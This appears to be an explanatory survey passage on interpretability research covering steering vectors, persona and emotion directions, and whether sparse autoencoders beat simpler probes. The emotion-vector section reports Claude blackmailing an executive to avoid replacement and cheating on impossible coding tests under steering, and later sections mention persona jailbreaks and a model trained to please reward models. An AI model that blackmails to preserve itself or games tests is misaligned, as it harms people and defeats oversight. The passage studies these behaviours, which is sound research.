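Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how far contrastive activation addition can push a behaviour before it damages a model's abilities. He used four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and willingness to be corrected. For each behaviour, he chose the layer that gave the most control. He then chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

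He then tested these settings on new questions without changing them. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of the settings still shifted the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit on every benchmark. This rose to 73% with a limit of 3 points and 77% with a limit of 5. A setting failed if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval went past the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point are probably due to noise.

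The directions worked much better than random vectors of the same length, and better than directions computed from shuffled labels, so the effects can't come merely from disturbing the model. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks didn't test, and effects measured on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free-form answers.

### The Assistant Axis

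In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the range of characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. They removed answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

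In a principal component analysis of these vectors, 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variation among roles. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The model's default assistant character was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The roles had similar positions along this component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

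Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the average role vector. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71. The labelled contrast and the unlabelled analysis thus roughly agree, though the analysis covered only variation among roles the researchers had chosen. OpenAI used a dictionary to find an assistant persona latent in GPT-4o, which seems to capture a related contrast.

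Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Without steering, models in simulated conversations stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own awareness.

A model's position on the axis moderately predicted how often it gave harmful answers on the next turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. The roles "angel" and "demon" are at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

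To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis and τ is the minimum value for the projection v·h of the activation h. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, the formula adds 3 units along v. If the projection is 12, the activation is unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does nothing when the model is already in its normal range, and it never pushes the projection past τ.

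Caps in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut the rate of harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on four benchmarks. The researchers picked the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, so the effect on new tests could be smaller. The remaining harmful answers suggest that the axis is only part of what makes the jailbreaks work. Lu and colleagues think the assumption that the assistant character corresponds to a linear direction is "likely flawed".

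### Emotion concepts in Claude

The largest published effects on serious misbehaviour are in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the mean activation over its stories and subtracting the mean across all the emotions.

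They also tried to remove confounds by recording activations on emotionally neutral text, finding the main directions of variation there, and projecting these out of the emotion vectors. This removes confounds that also vary in neutral text, but not those specific to emotional stories.

In the first experiment, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the ratings predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).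 This is better evidence than steering alone, because the same directions track the unmodified model's preferences and can change them.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested two kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write code for tests that no honest solution can pass. The table shows how often Claude used blackmail in the first scenario and cheated in the second. The steering strength was 5% of the typical length of a residual-stream vector.

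| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These results come from one blackmail scenario and one set of seven impossible coding tasks. On the coding tasks, steering strongly towards "desperate" rather than strongly away from it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

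The effects on misconduct are large but not straightforward. Blackmail peaked at a low level of steering towards "angry" and then declined, partly because Claude, when steered more strongly, told the whole company about the affair and could no longer threaten to reveal it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more sycophantic. Steering away from these three reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher.

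The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude has subjective experience. They also report a failure that is useful for judging other probes. A classifier they trained to detect a speaker's underlying emotion, even when the speaker doesn't express it, was right on 39% to 83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

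### Steering that backfires

Most of these results are averages, which can hide many failures. If steering raises the score by 2 on 60 inputs and lowers it by 1 on 40, the average effect is +0.8, even though steering backfired on 40% of the inputs.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Some of the variation between inputs came from irrelevant factors, even though the researchers had balanced the positions of the answers when they extracted the vectors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector.

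Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets on behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors from individual pairs of contrasting examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average direction. If the difference vectors point in very different directions, their average may fit few of them.

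Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The representation may be curved, or one name may cover several things, each with its own direction. There is some evidence that sycophancy is several things. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes generalised well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Deception showed no clear clusters. The experiments covered only two fairly small Llama models.

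Refusal is a further behaviour that researchers have linked to low-dimensional structure in the residual stream.

### A direction the model may not use

Even if steering works on every input, the model may not normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed a version of this problem for activation patching. Like Cunningham and colleagues' swap of names, patching copies a value from another prompt, here along a single direction v. Patching from prompt A into prompt B replaces B's activation b with b + (v·a − v·b)v, where a is A's activation. If the output changes to match A's, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

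Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to the second, but it is zero on both prompts. Let the activations on the two prompts be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and patch b along v = (0.71, 0.71) so that its projection matches a's. The projections of a and b are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to b, which gives (0, 1).

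The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Yet neither coordinate has the role that v appears to have in the experiment. The first direction, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, doesn't distinguish the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found real examples of the illusion in MLP neurons, including in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. MLP blocks are especially vulnerable because W₂ maps a long list of neuron activations to a shorter vector, so many directions in neuron space have no effect on the block's output. The researchers argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. In one residual-stream case, further experiments confirmed that the model uses the direction.

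The persona, assistant and emotion vectors all come from the residual stream, which is somewhat reassuring. But steering can activate a dormant direction more easily than patching can, because the researcher chooses how much of the direction to add and it doesn't have to vary between prompts. A difference of means does vary between its two sets of examples, but one that varies when someone tells the model to flatter could still be dormant when the model flatters spontaneously.

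Measuring the vectors when the model isn't being steered helps to rule this out. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, prompts that led to more blackmail also activated the "desperate" vector more strongly, and the "loving" vector was active during the most sycophantic parts of Claude's answers. But neither vector is specific to the behaviour it accompanies, since a kind answer, for example, can also be honest.

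### Would a dictionary have found it?

Some difference-of-means directions carry over to new situations, where they both track behaviour and change it. This supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and extends it from simple topics to parts of complex behaviour. The existence of a difference-of-means direction is not evidence by itself, because any two sets of activations with different means have one.

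An unsupervised dictionary may not contain the same directions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared persona vectors for Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The dictionary was a crosscoder trained on the activations of Llama and Qwen3 8B together, so a shared latent has one direction in each model. The highest cosine similarity between a latent and the persona vector was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

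The squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the latent. Even for sycophancy, this is only about 14%, so nobody would have found these persona vectors by looking through the latents one at a time.

The latents captured more together than they did individually. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the shared latents most similar to Llama's sycophancy vector and averaged their directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The dictionary therefore contained latents that could be combined into a direction for sycophancy, but choosing them required a labelled direction. The comparison also does not settle whether the dictionary had split a single feature into pieces or the sycophancy vector had mixed several features together.

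## Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary's latents against one. They can test the latents indirectly, on practical tasks. If latents match the model's own concepts, researchers should be better at detecting or changing a concept with a dictionary than without one. The best tasks are ones that people care about for other reasons, such as spotting harmful requests, because researchers then have to compare the dictionary with every other way of doing the job.

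In early 2025, three groups published comparisons of dictionaries with simpler methods. The dictionaries mostly performed worse, often against methods as simple as logistic regression or a difference of means.

### Sparse probing

A probe that uses a whole activation vector has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may fit chance patterns in the data when training examples are few or badly labelled. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, which makes this less likely, provided those latents represent relevant concepts.

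Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this helps on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. To build a sparse probe, they passed Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activation, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

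The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With this many datasets and SAEs, some sparse probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated having to choose a probe before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with sparse probes among the options and once without. Suppose a sparse probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.88, while logistic regression has 0.90 and 0.89. Including the sparse probe then lowers the recorded test AUC by 0.01, because its higher validation AUC gets it chosen over logistic regression.

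With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This is unsurprising, since a probe trained on enough good data has little room to improve. But sparse probes also brought no improvement on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. When the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression.

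One of these failures has a clear cause. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected whether English sentences mention a living room with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent worked across languages, but this one seems to represent an English phrase, so its description is too broad.

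Work at Anthropic in 2024 found a slight advantage for probes built on latents, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text rather than only its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. However, the SAE probes were now reading the whole text while the baselines still read one token. When the researchers added a baseline that reads every token and learns how much weight to give each, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win.

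They did find that dictionaries had one narrow advantage, in detecting wrong labels. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled "grammatical". Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and judged 25% of the labels wrong. Logistic regression also exposed many of these errors, but the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because a probe with only one latent has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes.

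### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted results on a single task that matters more for safety. They tried to detect harmful user requests from Gemma 2 9B's activations. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible.

The 4,046 training prompts included harmless requests and harmful ones, some of them inside jailbreaks. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for its word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless framings that were absent from the probes' training data.

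An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on other prompts of the same kinds. But they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds, where the researchers had expected sparse probes to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

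Part of the problem is that the SAE's reconstruction omits some information from the original activation, and no choice of latents can restore it. Training a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered its score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones.

The rest is harder to explain. "Harmful intent" may depend on many concepts and on the labelers' values, in which case even a perfect dictionary couldn't capture it in a few latents. But the linear probe's success would then be surprising. The model may instead have a fairly simple concept of harmful intent that the SAE learned badly. Or the dictionary may contain latents for accidental patterns in the training prompts as well as for the relevant concepts, so a probe restricted to latents could still rely on those patterns.

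Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few clear successes seemed to involve niche tasks. The team therefore made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it didn't call them useless, and it recommended work on known faults such as feature absorption over further gains in reconstruction.

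### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. Each concept therefore came with a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

The methods that learn from labelled examples used 72 texts containing each concept, written by a language model, and, for contrast, 72 ordinary answers from the model under study. The detection test was harder because it included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

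In the steering test, Gemma answered everyday instructions while the researchers steered it toward a concept. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. An answer that only repeats the concept's name scores zero overall. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

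The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
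| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection comes from the descriptions of the latents. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually did contain a latent that fires on the right texts. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so detecting most of these concepts can't require much insight into the model.

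Better selection did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction that reliably detects a concept can therefore be poor at producing it.

Several methods that learn from labelled examples steered worse than SAEs, and a difference of means beat the SAE latent on only 59% of concepts (counting a tie as half a win). The gap between steering with directions and just asking the model to mention the concept was much larger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE scores partly reflect Neuronpedia's descriptions, which often name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

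### Better labels for the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on that weakness. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent counted as predicting a tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored every pairing of a latent and a tag by precision and recall, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They then dropped latents with little expected effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs.

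With these pairs, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though still not as well as prompting. The improvement also appeared in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop their method. When they repeated the test with 100 random latents and Neuronpedia's descriptions, they got roughly AxBench's low scores. This suggests that the choice of latents and labels made the difference, and not some other change in the experiment. (They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.)

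This is good evidence against the claim that latents can't steer, but the test differs from AxBench's. AxBench tested each method on every concept in a list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with thousands of latents and kept those that matched a tag well. Someone who needs to control a particular behaviour can't choose it from the 50 that a dictionary handles best. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, possibly because they are simpler, so LoRA might have too.

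The method needs labelled data, as a difference of means does, and the difference of means may still be better when both have it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. A difference of means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 among an SAE's latents. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

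Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They consider it useful in research, where successful steering is evidence that a latent's label is right.

### Are the dictionaries improving?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs are young, so later designs may still beat simpler methods. To detect small improvements, researchers need accurate ways to score a dictionary, and most use SAEBench, a collection of tests.

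In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) benchmark. He first scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much each test's score varied by chance. From this he calculated how large the difference between two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
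| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | How well one latent sorts texts by a known label | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | As above, with fewer datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's firing from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes an attribute of one entity but not of related ones | 0.706 | 0.004 |
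| Spurious correlation removal | How much of a classifier's known bias disappears with 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 50 latents harms one classifier and spares similar ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last test is nearly useless for a single comparison, since the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. When Chanin tested SAEs saved at many points during training, removing 500 latents in each test, scores on both this test and spurious correlation removal got worse as training went on. At face value, this would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal could give higher scores to SAEs that had recovered the features less well. Chanin recommends against using either test to judge SAEs.

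The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best for each seed. If a researcher runs such a test once on similar designs, the differences will therefore mostly be noise. Reconstruction scores are more consistent, but a high one doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports dictionaries that explain about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recover less than a tenth of the true features.

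Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. It adapts Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment, so SAEBench's problems give little reason to doubt their negative result. Those problems give more reason to doubt many of the small gains claimed since then.

### Finding what nobody labelled

In comments on the DeepMind post, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks disputed what the probing results mean. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and the answer could be no for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

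I think he is right that a failed sparse probe doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. A small gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concepts.

The same reply suggested that SAEs are most promising for discovery. A probe can only detect what somebody has already labelled, whereas a dictionary can reveal a pattern nobody had thought of. Judging SAEs by discovery changes the original test. The change is fair, because finding unexpected problems is a large part of what safety researchers want, but it means SAEs must also be compared with methods such as clustering, reading the data, or asking another language model to read it.

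The evidence so far is mixed. While preparing their prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They doubt that they would have caught this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where a punctuation latent scored 0.82 because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. But when they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation, so it would have revealed the flaw too. Marks similarly concedes that semantic search of the training data was a good baseline in the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective.

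Marks sees more value in cases where researchers know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. If every doctor in a training set is male, for example, a classifier for doctors may rely on gender, and no example in the data distinguishes gender from profession. With a dictionary, someone can read the latents' descriptions and remove the latents for gender. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this on a set of biographies, but deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too. He concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects dictionaries to help where no such shortcut exists.

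### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that also needs no labelled concepts but doesn't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The activation verbaliser describes a single activation vector in English. The activation reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original vector from that description alone.

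As in an SAE, the training score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original. But unlike an SAE, the verbaliser isn't limited to a fixed set of latents. It can combine any concepts it has words for and describe how they relate. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

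However, the score rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, and doesn't directly reward accuracy. A plausible guess or a habitual phrase may score as well as an accurate description.

Anthropic ran an audit that is closer to the discovery test than any of the probing experiments. AI agents without access to the training data investigated a model with a deliberately planted fault. They had to identify its cause, a tendency to please the reward models that score answers during training. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% of runs, while agents with SAE tools or conversation alone essentially never did.

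This is a real advantage on a hard task, though the result comes from the method's developer and concerns one planted fault. Also, 88% of runs failed to find the right answer. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72%, but an investigator who didn't already know the cause would still have to work out which run was right.

That is difficult because a natural language autoencoder's descriptions often contain invented details. The Decoder reports that their general themes are right about 64% of the time, but specific claims, such as quotations and numbers, are right only 24% of the time. An SAE latent can also have a misleading label, but its activation on a token is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat and compare across millions of texts. A natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of compute to run and reads only one layer.

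Its descriptions are therefore most useful as leads to check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. From early in the prompt, the descriptions indicated that the user was a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected that the training data paired English prompts with replies in other languages. They later found such data.

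## Does a dictionary recover the model's own features?

Doing better or worse than a simpler method on a benchmark doesn't establish whether a dictionary matches a model's own concepts. Researchers have therefore also tested the match more directly, by working out what a correct dictionary would look like and checking whether real ones match that description.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call units canonical if they are unique (there is only one correct set), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (none of them breaks down into smaller units).

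If SAEs found canonical units, the features they learned would not depend on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, and would stop changing once the dictionary was large enough. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently large dictionary might reach such a set of true features.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching, and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the added latent duplicates it.

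There were too many combinations for the researchers to test them all, so they sorted latents by direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In GPT-2, adding novel latents usually reduced the error.

The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error rises from 2.7 on other text to 3.3 when this latent is active, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some of the information about "make sure", rather than just describing it with a different mixture of latents.

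The other latents in the larger dictionary overlap with latents in the smaller one, so the researchers swapped them in for their close matches. They turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one by adding the novel latents and swapping the rest, then continued in steps up to 12,288 latents. Every step added novel latents, so each smaller dictionary was incomplete.

This doesn't rule out that a much larger dictionary could be complete. But Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million latents, still had none for many of the London boroughs that Claude could name.

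### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that the latents in the larger dictionaries were composites. This would be expected if the sparsity penalty is lower for a single "red triangle" latent than for separate colour and shape latents.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE directions are composites by using a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four parts. The parts of the "Albert Einstein" latent included science and scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. The "Android operating system" latent broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

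Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This suggests that some latents in larger dictionaries are combinations of the latents that smaller dictionaries learn.

The evidence that many latents are not atomic is good, but it has limits. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving a large part of a typical latent unexplained. A direction can also have interpretable parts without the model treating it as a combination. For example, a model might have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies close to that of "scientist" because the two call for similar predictions. To decide between these accounts, we would need evidence about how later layers use the direction.

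### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides a general latent into narrower ones, is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to identify, and they can be used together to detect the letter in either case.

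Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and still seems to mean what it did before. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so text about a dog produces (1, 1). If we ignore the directions for other species, text about any other animal produces (1, 0). The table compares two dictionaries that each have two latents and rebuild every vector exactly.

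| Text | Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Latents along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another animal, (1, 0) | 1 active, L1 cost 1.0 | 1 active, L1 cost 1.0 |
| A dog, (1, 1) | 2 active, L1 cost 2.0 | 1 active, L1 cost 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower loss on dogs and no higher loss on other animals, so training favours it. The lower loss requires the "animal" latent to output 0 on dogs. An encoder row of (1, −1) achieves this, giving 1 on another animal and 0 on a dog. The latent's direction still matches "animal" exactly, but the latent now activates only on animals other than dogs.

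A small dictionary makes a "red triangle" latent somewhat less likely, because red things and triangles also occur separately and the combination needs a third latent. It does not reduce the chance of a latent that merges "dog" with "animal", because "dog" never occurs without "animal" and the merged latent can replace the pure "dog" latent without any loss.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this using four orthogonal synthetic features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, one latent combined both directions, and the latent for the more common feature did not activate when both were present.

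"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in real models using a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter. One latent in Gemma 2 2B seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of just 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

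Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model's knowledge that "short" starts with S had therefore moved into that latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. First letters are an unusual kind of feature, so the rate may differ for concepts such as deception. But training for sparsity favors absorption for any concept that has common special cases. A monitor that relies on one "deception" latent could therefore miss a whole category of deception.

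### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so as to maximise the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once for encoder rows and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

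For an MLP block in Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents were less interpretable on average, but some were very easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

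Agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, but rose with longer training. Absorption seems to get worse with longer training, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause of seed dependence. They attribute the dependence to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve).

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

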